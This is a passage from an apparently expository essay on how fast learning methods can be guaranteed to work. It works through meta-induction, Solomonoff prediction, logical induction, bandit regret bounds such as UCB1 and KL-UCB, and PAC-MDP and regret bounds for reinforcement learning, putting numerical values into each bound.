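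The theorem doesn't apply to slot machines, because it needs data that can conclusively refute a hypothesis, and no run of payouts strictly rules out odds of 0.6. For such cases, Genin studied whether a method's chance of giving the right answer can fall as the data grow. It can, even for standard tests. One such test classifies a machine's odds as different from 0.5 only if a 0.5 machine would give a result at least that lopsided less than 5% of the time. With six or seven pulls, this requires all the results to be the same. On a 0.6 machine, the chance of correctly finding a difference falls from 5.1% with six pulls to 3.0% with seven. Genin showed that in many settings there are methods that keep every such drop below a chosen size. This constrains the short run, but a method that starts badly and improves very slowly can satisfy it.

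### Following the forecaster with the best record

Reichenbach discussed a clairvoyant who might predict better than the straight rule, and answered that we would still need induction to check the clairvoyant's record. Gerhard Schurz turned this answer into a method he calls meta-induction. In each round, each of m forecasting methods makes a prediction, and the meta-inductivist predicts a weighted average of them, giving more weight to methods with a better record. The guarantee on its performance comes from a branch of machine learning called prediction with expert advice.

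Scores in each round lie between 0 and 1, and the scoring must be such that an average prediction does at least as well as the average of the individual scores. Each method's weight is e^(η × its total score so far), where η is a constant that determines how fast the weights react. The proof tracks the logarithm of the sum of all the weights, which starts at ln m. In each round it rises by at most η times the meta-inductivist's own score, plus η²/8. At the end it must be at least η times the best method's total score, since the sum includes that method's weight. Combining these facts gives

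best method's total − own total ≤ (ln m)/η + ηn/8

after n rounds. The first term is the price of starting with no idea which method is best, and the second is the price of overreacting to luck. If n is known in advance, the best choice is η = √(8 ln m / n), which makes the two terms equal. The shortfall per round is then at most

√(ln m / 2n).

For 100 methods and 1,000 rounds, this is 0.048 per round, or 48 over the whole run. If n is not known in advance, η has to change during the run. Schurz's bound for that case is 1.77 × √(ln m / n), which is 0.12 after 1,000 rounds and falls to 0.05 only after about 5,800 rounds.

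Unlike Reichenbach's result, this one holds at a stated time, with every constant filled in, for every possible sequence of events, including one chosen by an adversary. It guarantees a score close to that of the best of the 100 methods on the events that actually occurred, but not that the forecasts will be good. If the best method scores 0.9 a round, the meta-inductivist scores at least 0.85, but if the best scores 0.3, the guarantee is only about 0.25.

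Enlarging the pool does not remove the problem. There are 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 yes-or-no events, and for each there is a method that predicts it perfectly. A pool of all these methods is certain to contain one that scores 1 in every round. But ln m is now 693, so the permitted shortfall is 0.59 a round and the guaranteed score is only 0.41, less than the 0.5 earned by always predicting one half. Schurz has extended the long-run result to pools that grow over time, provided the number of methods grows more slowly than exponentially.

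The bound also compares methods only on the events that actually occurred. If forecasts influence what happens, as a forecast that a bank will fail may do, a different forecaster might have brought about better events, which the comparison ignores. The bound also requires the forecaster to see how every method would have scored in every round, whereas someone pulling levers sees only the reward from the lever they chose.

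Meta-induction needs a second step to answer Hume. Schurz argues that because inductive methods have had the best record so far, meta-induction justifies continuing to use them. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, objects that this supports induction at most for the next prediction, and only if induction's record is so good that it already has nearly all the weight. Henderson (2023) found no convincing argument for this step. Briesen, in *In Defence of Science*, is more favourable and counts meta-induction as one of two workable ways to rehabilitate Reichenbach.

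### Priors

When there are too many methods to weight equally, some must start with more weight than others. In the bound above, ln m then becomes ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the method used for comparison. Bayesians call these starting weights a prior, the probabilities assigned to the hypotheses before any data arrive.

Bayesians have limit theorems of their own. If the prior gives a general law any probability above zero, and every instance observed fits the law, the probability that the next instance will fit tends to 1. Under quite general conditions, people with different priors also come to agree as evidence accumulates. John Earman and Wesley Salmon point out in *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* that these results "give no information about how rapidly the limit is approached".

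Before a learner converges, its prior can determine its predictions. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.1 to "all emeralds are green" and 0.9 to "the first 999,999 emeralds are green and all later ones are blue". Both hypotheses predict the first 999,999 emeralds equally well, so seeing them doesn't change these probabilities. After 999,999 green emeralds, this person is still 90% sure that the next will be blue. If it is green, they immediately become certain that all emeralds are green. They have followed the rules of probability throughout, and the limit theorems all apply to them. The λ in Carnap's rules can similarly be read as a measure of how many observations it takes to outweigh the prior.

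### Solomonoff's cap on total error

Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that, like AIXI's, favours simpler computable sources. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true source. The source gets a weight of about 2^−K. In 1978 Solomonoff proved a bound on the total error over all time, which for a sequence of yes-or-no events is

Σ_{t=1…∞} E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

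where μ_t is the true probability that event t happens, M_t is the predictor's estimate, and E denotes the average over the source's randomness. If the true source takes 100 bits to describe, the total is at most 34.7. On average, then, the predictor can be off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,500 occasions, ever.

The bound does not specify when those occasions will occur. Suppose a slot machine pays with probability 0.5 until pull 10^100 and with probability 0.6 from then on. Because 10^100 is easy to describe, the program for this machine is only slightly longer, say by 50 bits, than the program for one that always pays with probability 0.5. The predictor will forecast almost exactly 0.5 for 10^100 pulls, and then be wrong by about 0.1 for some 1,700 pulls before it adjusts to the new odds. Its total error stays within the bound, but a person who started relying on it at the switch would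 get no warning.

K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes K by at most a constant, the length of a translation program, but a language can be designed to make that constant a million bits. The first predictions can therefore be almost anything, as with any other prior. The predictor is also not computable, so no one can run it.

*Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives a related bound. A learner sees items one at a time and labels each yes or no. The items may depend on each other in any way, as long as some program can generate them in a limited time, and the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a known class. The learner trains on synthetic sequences from a universal simulator, which imitates every such program at once. A single algorithm then achieves regret that grows more slowly than the number of items for all these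 processes, at a rate that depends on the complexity of the true process.

The rate is slow. With T rounds and N synthetic sequences, one term in the bound is

D × T / log₂(1 + N/T)

where D measures how far the simulator is from the true process, and is larger for more complex processes. If N = T² and D = 100, and the bound's unspecified constant is 1, this term stays above T until T reaches about 10^30. Until then the bound is vacuous, since a learner can make at most T mistakes. Voitovych and colleagues also show that the condition on the labels cannot simply be dropped. If no rule in the class fits them, there are simple classes for which no learner that relies on whole synthetic sequences can keep its regret below a constant share of T. Learners do much better if the simulator can also continue a sequence from the point it has actually reached, but for the universal simulator this is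 computationally hard under standard assumptions.

### Logical induction

Solomonoff's predictor has unlimited computing power, so it is never uncertain about the result of a calculation. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and co-authors proposed a theory for reasoners that are uncertain about such results. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day as it finds more proofs. The theory treats these probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement turns out to be true and 0 if it turns out to be false. The prices must not allow any trader whose strategy an efficient program can compute to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

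This condition implies that the inductor's probabilities converge and are consistent with each other in the limit. It also implies that if an efficient program generates a series of theorems, the probability the inductor assigns to the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs are far too long to find by then. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the nth digit being a 7 tends to 10%.

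All of these are limit properties and, like the limit guarantees for agents, they can hold despite a bad start. A program that sets arbitrary prices for its first million days can still satisfy the condition, because traders can make only a finite profit from those prices.

The algorithm that Garrabrant and co-authors constructed caps what each trader can win, but the cap is too large to help in practice. The algorithm lists all efficient traders and gives each about half as much weight as the one before, so the proof allows the hundredth trader to win more than 10^30 before the prices must stop offering it a profit. If only that trader's strategy picks up the pattern someone cares about, the theorem allows the prices to miss the pattern for longer than anyone could wait.

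## Finite-time regret bounds in the simplest case: choosing between slot machines

Unlike Schurz's forecaster, an agent at two slot machines sees only the payout from the lever it pulled, so it has to use some pulls to learn about the other one. *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (Lai and Robbins, 1985) describes an early rule of Robbins's for doing this. The agent draws up two lists of pull numbers in advance, each increasingly sparse. It pulls the left lever on the pulls in one list and the right lever on those in the other. On all other pulls, it chooses the lever with the higher average payout so far.

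This rule guarantees that the average reward approaches the better machine's in the limit. The speed of convergence depends on how sparse the lists are, and the best sparsity depends on the odds, which the agent doesn't know. Lai and Robbins therefore looked for rules in which the results determine when to go back to a lever.

### How UCB1 chooses a lever

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this idea into a very simple algorithm, UCB1 (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"). The agent pulls each lever once. Before every later pull it gives each lever the score

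average payout so far + √(2 ln t / s)

where t is the total number of pulls so far and s is the number of pulls of that lever. It then pulls the lever with the highest score. The second term, the width, is an allowance for bad luck. It shrinks as the agent pulls the lever and grows very slowly while the agent neglects it, so every lever eventually gets another turn.

Suppose that after 1,000 pulls the agent has pulled the 0.6 lever 900 times and the 0.5 lever 100 times, and that both averages equal the true odds. The scores are 0.6 + 0.124 = 0.724 and 0.5 + 0.372 = 0.872, so the agent pulls the worse lever next and keeps pulling it until the scores are equal. If the averages matched the true odds throughout, the worse lever would get about 250 of the first 1,000 pulls.

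### Where the bound comes from

Auer and colleagues bound the number of times the agent pulls the worse lever. Let Δ be the gap between the two machines' odds. When the agent pulls the worse lever, that lever's score must be at least as high as the other's, which requires at least one of these:

- The better lever's average is below its true odds by its width or more.
- The worse lever's average is above its true odds by its width or more.
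- The worse lever's width is more than Δ/2.

Once the agent has pulled the worse lever 8 ln n / Δ² times, the width stays at or below Δ/2 through pull n, which rules out the last case. In each of the other two cases, an average misses its true mean by at least the width. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of s payouts between 0 and 1 misses the true mean by a or more, in a given direction, with probability at most e^(−2sa²). When a is the width, this bound equals e^(−4 ln t), or 1/t⁴.

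The number of earlier pulls of each lever is itself random, so the proof adds up these probabilities over every possible pair of numbers. There are at most t² pairs, which gives 2/t² for pull t, and the sum of 2/t² over all t is π²/3, or about 3.3. The expected number of pulls of the worse lever is therefore at most 8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3. Each of them costs Δ, so

expected regret after n pulls ≤ 8 ln n / Δ + (1 + π²/3) Δ.

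With more than two levers, there is one such expression for each lever that is worse than the best.

This bound holds for every n with the same algorithm, which doesn't require n or the odds as input. The payouts can be any numbers between 0 and 1 and needn't be independent, as long as each lever's expected payout stays the same whatever has happened before.

### Putting the numbers in

For the 0.5 and 0.6 machines, Δ is 0.1 and the bound is 80 ln n + 0.43, which is about 737 at 10,000 pulls. An agent that pulled the wrong lever every time would have a regret of 1,000, so the bound rules out little. It allows about 7,370 wrong pulls, while an agent that tossed a coin would make only about 5,000.

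The bound is larger than the worst possible regret until about pull 7,100, and it doesn't show that UCB1 does better than choosing by coin flip until about pull 15,400. After that it becomes strong, because ln n grows very slowly. At a million pulls the bound is 1,106, while the worst possible regret is 100,000.

The burn-in depends heavily on the gap. If the machines pay with probabilities 0.5 and 0.51, the bound is about 800 ln n and stays vacuous until about 1.1 million pulls. This burn-in is more than 150 times as long as it would be with a gap ten times larger.

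### The best possible long-run rate

Lai and Robbins had already shown how much of this any algorithm must pay. Their theorem covers every consistent algorithm. For such an algorithm, the ratio of expected regret to ln n must eventually be at least Δ/D, or come arbitrarily close to it. For machines that pay 0 or 1 with odds 0.5 and 0.6,

D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.0204.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence one pull of the 0.5 lever gives, on average, against the hypothesis that its odds are 0.6.

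The minimum exists because the agent has to keep checking the worse lever in case it is really the better one. If that lever paid slightly more than 0.6, the chance that m pulls would produce results typical of a 0.5 lever would be about e^(−0.0204m). An agent that then gave up on it would lose a little on every remaining pull, so its expected regret in that case is proportional to n × e^(−0.0204m). Consistency requires this regret to grow more slowly than any positive power of n, so m has to be at least about ln n / 0.0204, or 49 ln n. Each pull of the worse lever loses 0.1 on average, so the minimum regret is about 4.9 ln n.

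| Pulls | Worst possible regret | UCB1's bound | 4.9 ln n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 369 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 553 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 737 | 45 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,106 | 68 |

The leading term in UCB1's bound is about 16 times larger than 4.9 ln n. A factor of 4 comes from the proof, which requires the worse lever's width to fall to half the gap. In the long run the better lever's width goes to zero, so the worse lever's width only needs to fall to the whole gap. Results from Fan and Glynn imply that UCB1's regret on these machines eventually grows as about 20 ln n.

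Another factor of 4 arises because the algorithm's widths are set for rewards with a standard deviation of 1, while payouts of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. The last 2% is the difference between D and 2Δ², the smallest D can be for a given gap.

Auer and colleagues also analysed a more complicated algorithm, UCB2. The leading term of its regret bound can be made as close as one likes to ln n / (2Δ), or 5 ln n here, but the constant added to the bound grows without limit as the term approaches that value.

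### Why 4.9 ln n is not a floor

The last column of the table does not give the least that any good algorithm could lose. At 100 pulls the formula gives 23, but no agent can lose more than 10. The formula stays above the worst possible regret until about pull 275, and above the regret of a coin-tossing agent until about pull 630.

The theorem concerns only the ratio as n goes to infinity. An agent that pulls the left lever a million times and then runs a good algorithm is still consistent, and if the left lever is better, the agent's regret after those million pulls is zero.

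Even well-designed algorithms have regret below the formula for a long time. For the best of them, the gap grows like ln(ln n), and Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016) proved in *Explore First, Exploit Next* that no algorithm with a UCB1-style upper bound for every pair of machines can have a gap of larger order. Their proof gives an explicit lower bound on regret for large n. With the constants from UCB1's own bound, however, this lower bound is negative until n reaches several quadrillion, so it gives no information at any n an agent will reach.

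### Linear at first, logarithmic later

At the start, no algorithm has enough evidence to tell the machines apart, so regret grows roughly in proportion to the number of pulls. Garivier and colleagues proved this for every bandit problem, assuming only that the algorithm pulls the best lever at least as often, on average, as random choice would. With K levers, the expected number of pulls of a given worse lever is then at least

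(n/K) × (1 − √(2nD)).

When n is at most 1/(8D), the regret is at least half that of choosing at random. With two levers, this means at least a quarter of the pulls go to the worse one.

For the 0.5 and 0.6 machines, that phase is proven to last at least about 6 pulls. For a gap of 0.01, the proven minimum is about 625. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues, the phase seemed to last longer than proven. Adding machines also prolongs it. If one machine pays with probability 0.6 and nine pay with probability 0.5, at least 45% of the first 61 pulls go to the worse machines, by another of their bounds.

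A transition follows, in which differences begin to show. Regret grows like ln n only after that, as the agent occasionally rechecks a lever it has almost ruled out. Garivier and colleagues warn that applications may often never reach this last phase, especially with many levers.

Suppose an owner has 500 pulls to use on machines with a gap of 0.01. The most that anyone can lose is 5, and a coin-tosser loses 2.5 on average. By the theorem, any algorithm that meets the condition loses at least 1.25, so it can save the owner at most 1.25 compared with tossing a coin. UCB1's logarithmic bound at that point is about 4,970, which is so far above the maximum possible loss that it doesn't help predict what will happen.

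### Bounds that hold for every gap at once

UCB1 doesn't need Δ to run, but its owner needs Δ to calculate the bound. The bound is also misleading when the gap is small, because the term 8 ln n / Δ goes to infinity as Δ approaches zero, even though pulling the worse of two nearly equal levers loses almost no reward.

Combining it with the obvious cap of Δn gives a bound that doesn't mention the gap. If Δ is small, Δn is the smaller of the two, and if Δ is large, 8 ln n / Δ is. The worst gap is the one that makes them equal, Δ = √(8 ln n / n), and there both are

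√(8 n ln n).

At 10,000 pulls this bound is largest when the gap is 0.086, where it equals 858. So UCB1's expected regret after 10,000 pulls is at most about 860, whatever the odds of the two machines. By about pull 33,000, its average regret per pull is below 0.05 for every pair. No algorithm can give a similar guarantee for finding the better machine, with one number of pulls that is enough for every pair.

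After a million pulls, the gap-free bound is about 10,500, almost ten times the 1,106 that holds for a gap of 0.1. The gap-free bound is larger because it has to cover every pair of machines, including the worst pair, whose gap is 0.01 by then. That worst gap shrinks as the number of pulls grows, whereas the gap between an owner's two machines stays the same.

There is a genuine floor of this kind. Garivier and colleagues rederive a known result that for any algorithm, any K and any number of pulls n, some set of machines makes the expected regret at least

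(1/20) × min(√(Kn), n).

With two machines and 10,000 pulls, that is about 7. Unlike 4.9 ln n, this bound holds at the stated number of pulls and for any algorithm. But it is only guaranteed for some pair of machines, with odds of 1/2 and slightly more than 1/2, and the pair depends on n. An algorithm may do much better on the pair its owner has. *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case*, by Cesa-Bianchi, surveys bounds that do not assume fixed odds. They hold for any sequence of payouts and are tight to within logarithmic factors, but the agent has to randomize its choices.

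An owner who knows that the gap is at least d can get a different guarantee, a limit on the chance of choosing a worse lever at a given pull. Auer and colleagues analyse a rule that, at pull t, chooses a lever at random with probability cK/(d²t), or always if that exceeds 1, and otherwise pulls the lever with the best average so far. With two levers, d = 0.1 and c = 10, the rule chooses at random for the first 2,000 pulls. At pull 10,000, its chance of choosing the worse lever is at most 13%.

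This caps the risk on an individual pull, which a bound on total regret doesn't. But the guarantee fails if the true gap is smaller than d, and a cautious owner who sets d to 0.01 has to accept 200,000 random pulls.

### Rare runs with very large regret

All these bounds are on expected regret. KL-UCB, whose sensitivity to extra noise Fan and Glynn studied, reaches the best possible long-run rate of 4.9 ln n on the 0.5 and 0.6 machines. It scores each lever by the highest payout probability z that still fits its results, where z fits if s times the divergence between the observed average and z is at most about ln t. This uses the evidence better than UCB1's widths do, but leaves less allowance for bad luck.

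Suppose the 0.6 lever pays nothing on its first m pulls. KL-UCB's upper bound on its payout probability is then about 1 − t^(−1/m) at pull t, which stays below 0.5 until t reaches 2^m. The lever loses its first ten pulls in about one run in 9,500. In those runs, KL-UCB doesn't pull it again until about pull 1,000, when the regret is about 100.

If the eleventh pull also loses, the agent waits until about pull 2,000, and so on. Each further loss doubles the regret and multiplies the probability by 0.4. So doubling the regret makes it only 2.5 times rarer, and the probability of a regret above x falls roughly as

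x^(−1.32), where 1.32 = ln 0.4 / ln 0.5.

Fan and Glynn proved that this is the exact exponent for KL-UCB on these machines. No algorithm that attains the best long-run expected regret on them can have a thinner tail. For win probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, the exponent is 1.03, close to the exponent of 1 in the 1/x tail they found for continuous rewards.

Lucky streaks on the worse lever do much less harm, because an agent that overrates a lever keeps pulling it and soon finds out.

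The probability of large regret falls much faster with UCB1. Replacing the divergence in KL-UCB with the formula for bell-curve rewards with a standard deviation of 1 gives UCB1's score, so Fan and Glynn's theorem for KL-UCB with a mistaken noise level applies to UCB1. On the 0.5 and 0.6 machines the exponent is about 6.9, so doubling the regret makes it more than 100 times rarer. This faster fall comes from extra exploration, which raises UCB1's long-run expected regret to four times the minimum. These exponents describe how fast the probability falls, not how large it is at a given n.

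### The price of a thinner tail

Fan and Glynn also show how to build algorithms that fall between these two. Dividing the divergence in KL-UCB by 1 + b multiplies both the leading term of expected regret and the exponent of the tail by 1 + b. With b = 1, the agent's expected regret on the running example grows like 9.8 ln n and the exponent is 2.64, so a regret twice as large is about six times rarer. Fan and Glynn prove that no algorithm can guarantee an exponent of at least 1 + b for every set of machines in its class with less than 1 + b times the minimum expected regret.

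The extra exploration also protects against wrong assumptions. For example, one machine might pay 80% of the time overall, but 85% after a payout and 60% after a loss, while the other pays 70% of the time. This dependence between pulls violates KL-UCB's assumption of independence and lowers the exponent from 1.34 to 0.76. Because the exponent is now below 1, expected regret grows at least about as fast as n^0.24 instead of like ln n. A large enough b restores logarithmic growth. UCB1's finite-time bound doesn't cover the first machine either, because that machine's expected payout depends on the previous result.

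Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, extended the exact exponent for these tails to machines with any known, finite list of possible payouts, such as 0, 1, 5 and 20. For payouts that can take any value in a range, the best upper and lower bounds on the tail still differ. Panda and Agrawal leave the fragility of Thompson sampling to future work.

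A more drastic remedy is to force the agent to pull every lever a minimum number of times, whatever the results. *Reliable Scale-Free Bandits via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) analyses such an algorithm. Suppose the schedule requires g pulls of each lever by time n, and the rewards have bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ. The chance of a regret proportional to n is then roughly

e^(−gΔ²/(2σ²)),

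and no algorithm with the same expected number of pulls of the worse lever can make it smaller. For a gap of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, bringing that chance down to one in a million takes about 690 forced pulls of the worse lever, which cost 69 in regret. That is a moderate premium over 10,000 pulls, where the most an agent can lose is 1,000, and a poor bargain over 1,000 pulls, where the most it can lose is 100.

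The paper cites a 2025 theorem by Simchi-Levi and co-authors that no algorithm with slowly growing regret on every problem in a broad class can also have regret tails that shrink exponentially on all of them. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds the same kind of trade-off in problems where actions also change the state of the world. Its algorithm can be tuned for either smaller expected regret or a lower chance of very large losses.

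## Sample complexity and regret bounds for Markov decision processes, with the numbers put in

In a Markov decision process, unlike in a bandit problem, an action also changes the state, so the agent has to learn where each action leads as well as what reward it gives. It may also have to travel to reach the states it knows least about. R-MAX, which Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, is one of the simplest algorithms that has a finite-time guarantee in this setting and doesn't require resetting the environment.

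### R-MAX: assume paradise until the data show otherwise

R-MAX knows which states and actions exist but not what the actions do. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state and works as follows:

1. If it has tried an action in a state fewer than m times, it gives that pair the value 1/(1−γ), the most that any policy could earn.
2. Once it has m tries, it replaces the imaginary value with what it saw: the average reward, and how often each next state followed. It ignores any later data on that pair.
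3. It works out the best policy for this partly measured, partly imaginary world and follows it, planning again when another pair reaches m tries.

On the two slot machines, R-MAX pulls each lever m times and then sticks with whichever paid more. With m = 130, it chooses the better machine about 95% of the time.

In the workshop, suppose m is 100 and γ is 0.99, so every pair starts with a value of 100. The agent needs to try servicing a worn machine 100 times, so it repeatedly wears the machine out on purpose, which takes about ten runs each time. After about 1,300 steps it has measured all four pairs and almost certainly has the right policy.

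### How often the optimism can mislead

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, prove a limit on the number of steps on which R-MAX can act badly. In a world with S = 100 states, A = 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, so a tolerance ε of 1% of that range is 1.

The proof starts by choosing m. Small errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up over the discount horizon, so for each state-action pair they can total only about ε(1−γ)², or 1 in 10,000. That accuracy takes about 10^8 tries, and 100 possible next states multiply this by 100, so m is about 10^10.

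Now look about 460 steps ahead from any point in the run, beyond which the discounted rewards hardly matter. If the agent has less than a 0.5% chance of meeting an unmeasured pair in that time, its model is accurate for nearly everything it will meet, and its policy is close to optimal. Otherwise it has at least a 0.5% chance of collecting a new measurement. It can do that only SA × m times, or 4×10^12, before it has measured everything. Without constants and logarithms, the number of bad steps is therefore at most

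SA × m × 1/(1−γ) × 1/(ε(1−γ)) = S²A / (ε³(1−γ)^6),

which is 4×10^16. At a thousand steps a second, that is about 1.3 million years. The logarithms multiply it by another 15 or so at δ = 0.05, and the theorem leaves its constant unspecified.

### What the PAC-MDP guarantee promises

The formal name for this kind of result is a PAC-MDP guarantee. At step t the agent is in state s_t, and A_t stands for everything its algorithm would do from then on, including its future learning. The step counts as bad if

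V^{A_t}(s_t) < V*(s_t) − ε.

An algorithm's sample complexity is the number of bad steps it takes over an infinite run. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, for every ε and δ, its sample complexity is below some polynomial in S, A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1−γ) with probability at least 1−δ.

Strehl and colleagues point out that the definition doesn't limit "when the algorithm acts poorly or how poorly it acts on those timesteps". R-MAX's bad steps don't all come at the start. Suppose the workshop floods once every ten million steps. R-MAX starts with no data on the flooded state, so during a flood it will take every available action, including the worst, until it has tried each one m times. This could happen after the owner had watched it run perfectly for years.

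The comparison is also with the best the agent can do from its current state, so it leaves out damage the agent can't repair.

### Which exponent costs most

In 2009 the best general lower bound was about SA/ε², which is 400 steps in this example. The upper bound for R-MAX was 4×10^16 steps, fourteen orders of magnitude higher. Researchers then narrowed the gap from both sides.

Szita and Szepesvári modified R-MAX in 2010 and removed one factor of S and one of 1/ε. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, analysed a different optimistic algorithm and cut the horizon's exponent to 3. They also raised the floor. For any policy there is an MDP in which, with probability at least δ, the number of bad steps is at least

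c₁ × SA / (ε²(1−γ)³) × ln(c₂/δ),

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify.

| Result | Formula without constants and logarithms | Steps in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed Q-learning, upper bound | SA/(ε⁴(1−γ)^8) | 4×10^18 |
| R-MAX, upper bound | S²A/(ε³(1−γ)^6) | 4×10^16 |
| Szita and Szepesvári, upper bound | SA/(ε²(1−γ)^6) | 4×10^14 |
| Lattimore and Hutter, upper bound for any MDP | S²A/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4×10^10 |
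| Lattimore and Hutter, upper bound with at most two next states per action | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4×10^8 |
| Lattimore and Hutter, lower bound | SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) | 4×10^8 |

The horizon has the largest effect on the bounds. R-MAX's bound is 10^8 times the floor. A factor of 10^6 comes from having 1/(1−γ) to the sixth power instead of the third, and the other factor of 100 comes from the extra S. If γ rises to 0.999 and ε stays at 1, R-MAX's bound grows by a factor of a million and the floor by a thousand. It may be fairer to keep ε at 1% of the range, which is now 1,000, so ε rises to 10. R-MAX's bound then grows by a factor of a thousand and the floor by ten.

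The match in the last two rows is less exact than it looks. In this example, the logarithms in Lattimore and Hutter's upper bound multiply it by tens of thousands, which takes it above 10^13. The constant c₁ could also be very small, so an agent may not need as many as 4×10^8 steps.

### Where the floor comes from

In one state of Lattimore and Hutter's hard world, the agent chooses an action that leads to either a good state, which gives a reward of 1 per step, or a bad state, which gives 0. The agent stays in either one for about a discount horizon. Every action has even odds of leading to the good state except one, whose probability is higher by 16ε(1−γ), or 0.16 here. Finding that action is like finding the best of several slot machines with close odds, and it takes about 1/(ε²(1−γ)²) tries per action.

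The third factor of the horizon comes from waiting. Before each choice, the agent spends about 100 steps in a state where its actions make no difference. If it is going to choose the wrong action when it leaves, its value is already too low while it waits, so every step of waiting counts as bad.

The lower bound applies to the hardest MDP of a given size, and an ordinary one may be much easier. Wang, Blanchet and Glynn (2026), in *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, study an agent with a simulator that lets it test any action in any state. In the worst case, this agent also needs about SA/(ε²(1−γ)³) samples. But one of the three horizon factors of 1/(1−γ) can be replaced by the span, the difference in optimal value between the best and worst states.

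In the workshop, starting with a worn machine instead of a sound one means one extra service, so the span is only about 0.91, against a horizon of 100. At ε = 1, the small span cuts the leading term from 4 million samples to about 36,000. An owner who doesn't know the world can't calculate its span beforehand, but the algorithm doesn't need the span as an input to benefit from a small one.

### UCRL2 and the diameter

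A PAC-MDP guarantee does not cover the reward an agent loses by being in a bad state. When the workshop agent services a worn machine, it acts optimally from that state, so the step is not a mistake under the guarantee. The step still adds 0.91 to the agent's regret, because the best policy earns 0.91 a step on average and a service earns nothing.

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound with all constants explicit. Their algorithm, UCRL2, extends UCB1's optimism to MDPs. It considers every MDP that fits the data so far, picks the one in which an agent could earn the most reward, and follows the best policy for it. It computes a new policy whenever the number of samples for some state-action pair has doubled.

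The bound depends on the diameter D, which is the longest expected travel time between any two states when the agent takes the quickest route. In the workshop D is 10, because a sound machine takes ten runs on average to wear out. A diameter is necessary because one exploratory action can leave the agent up to D steps from anywhere useful. If it can't get back at all, D is infinite and the bound is empty. Otherwise, with probability at least 1−δ, the regret after T steps is at most

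34 × D × S × √(A × T × ln(T/δ)).

With D = 20, S = 10, A = 4 and δ = 0.05, this bound is larger than T, and therefore vacuous, until about 4.7 billion steps. It guarantees an average loss below 0.1 per step only after about 560 billion steps. Even for the workshop, which has two states and two actions, the bound is vacuous for the first 18 million steps.

Much of this burn-in comes from the constant 34 in the regret bound. Because the bound grows like √T, the burn-in grows with the square of the factor multiplying √T. Replacing 34 with 1 would reduce the first figure from 4.7 billion steps to 2.9 million.

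Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm there is an MDP with expected regret of at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). Their theorem requires at least ten states and ten actions. With D = 20 and S = A = 10, UCRL2's upper bound exceeds the maximum possible regret until about 12 billion steps, when the lower bound is about 74,000. At that point, the two theorems show only that the worst-case regret is between about 74,000 and the maximum of about 12 billion.

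### Joining the two kinds of guarantee

A PAC guarantee and a regret bound don't imply each other. On the slot machines, R-MAX with m = 130 satisfies a PAC guarantee with δ = 0.05, but in the 5% of runs where it fails, it keeps pulling the worse lever forever. Its expected regret after a million pulls is about 5,000, compared with at most 1,106 for UCB1. But UCB1 doesn't satisfy a PAC guarantee. Its confidence widths grow with time, so it returns to the worse lever infinitely often, and its number of bad pulls has no finite cap.

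Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill proposed Uniform-PAC in 2017 to get both a sample-complexity guarantee and a regret bound. They work with episodes, in which the agent acts for H steps and then starts over. Dann and Brunskill (2015) had argued that this setting suits tasks of limited length, such as tutoring a student for an exam. An algorithm is Uniform-PAC if, with probability at least 1−δ, one formula bounds, for every ε at once, the number of episodes that are more than ε short of optimal. An ordinary PAC guarantee covers only one ε, set beforehand.

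The regret bound follows from adding up areas. An episode with a shortfall of 0.3 counts as bad for every ε below 0.3, so the total shortfall equals the area under the curve of bad episodes against ε. Suppose that curve is at most C/ε². It also can't exceed the number of episodes, K. The two limits meet at ε = √(C/K), and the area under the lower of them is

K × √(C/K) + C / √(C/K) = 2√(CK).

With C = 100 and a million episodes, the regret is at most 20,000, or 0.02 per episode on average. If the curve falls like 1/ε³, as R-MAX's bound does, the regret bound grows like K^(2/3), where K is the number of episodes. Jaksch and colleagues say this is the best exponent that such PAC bounds can yield.

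The 2017 algorithm uses confidence widths that depend on how often the agent has tried an action, not on elapsed time. It therefore stops trying an action that is clearly worse, and with probability at least 1−δ its policies converge to the optimum. In the remaining runs it may settle permanently on the wrong action, as R-MAX can. The Uniform-PAC guarantee also does not identify which episodes will be bad.

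### Shrinking the burn-in

Most research since then has studied episodic MDPs, which reset after every H steps. The reset keeps one episode's mistakes from affecting the next, an optimistic assumption for an agent whose mistakes have lasting effects. If the transition probabilities can differ between steps of an episode, then for any algorithm there is an MDP on which its regret over K episodes grows like √(H³SAK). Regret also can't exceed HK, so the smallest regret an algorithm could guarantee for every such MDP is roughly the lower of the two. They are equal at K = HSA, which is 800 episodes for H = 20, S = 10 states and A = 4 actions.

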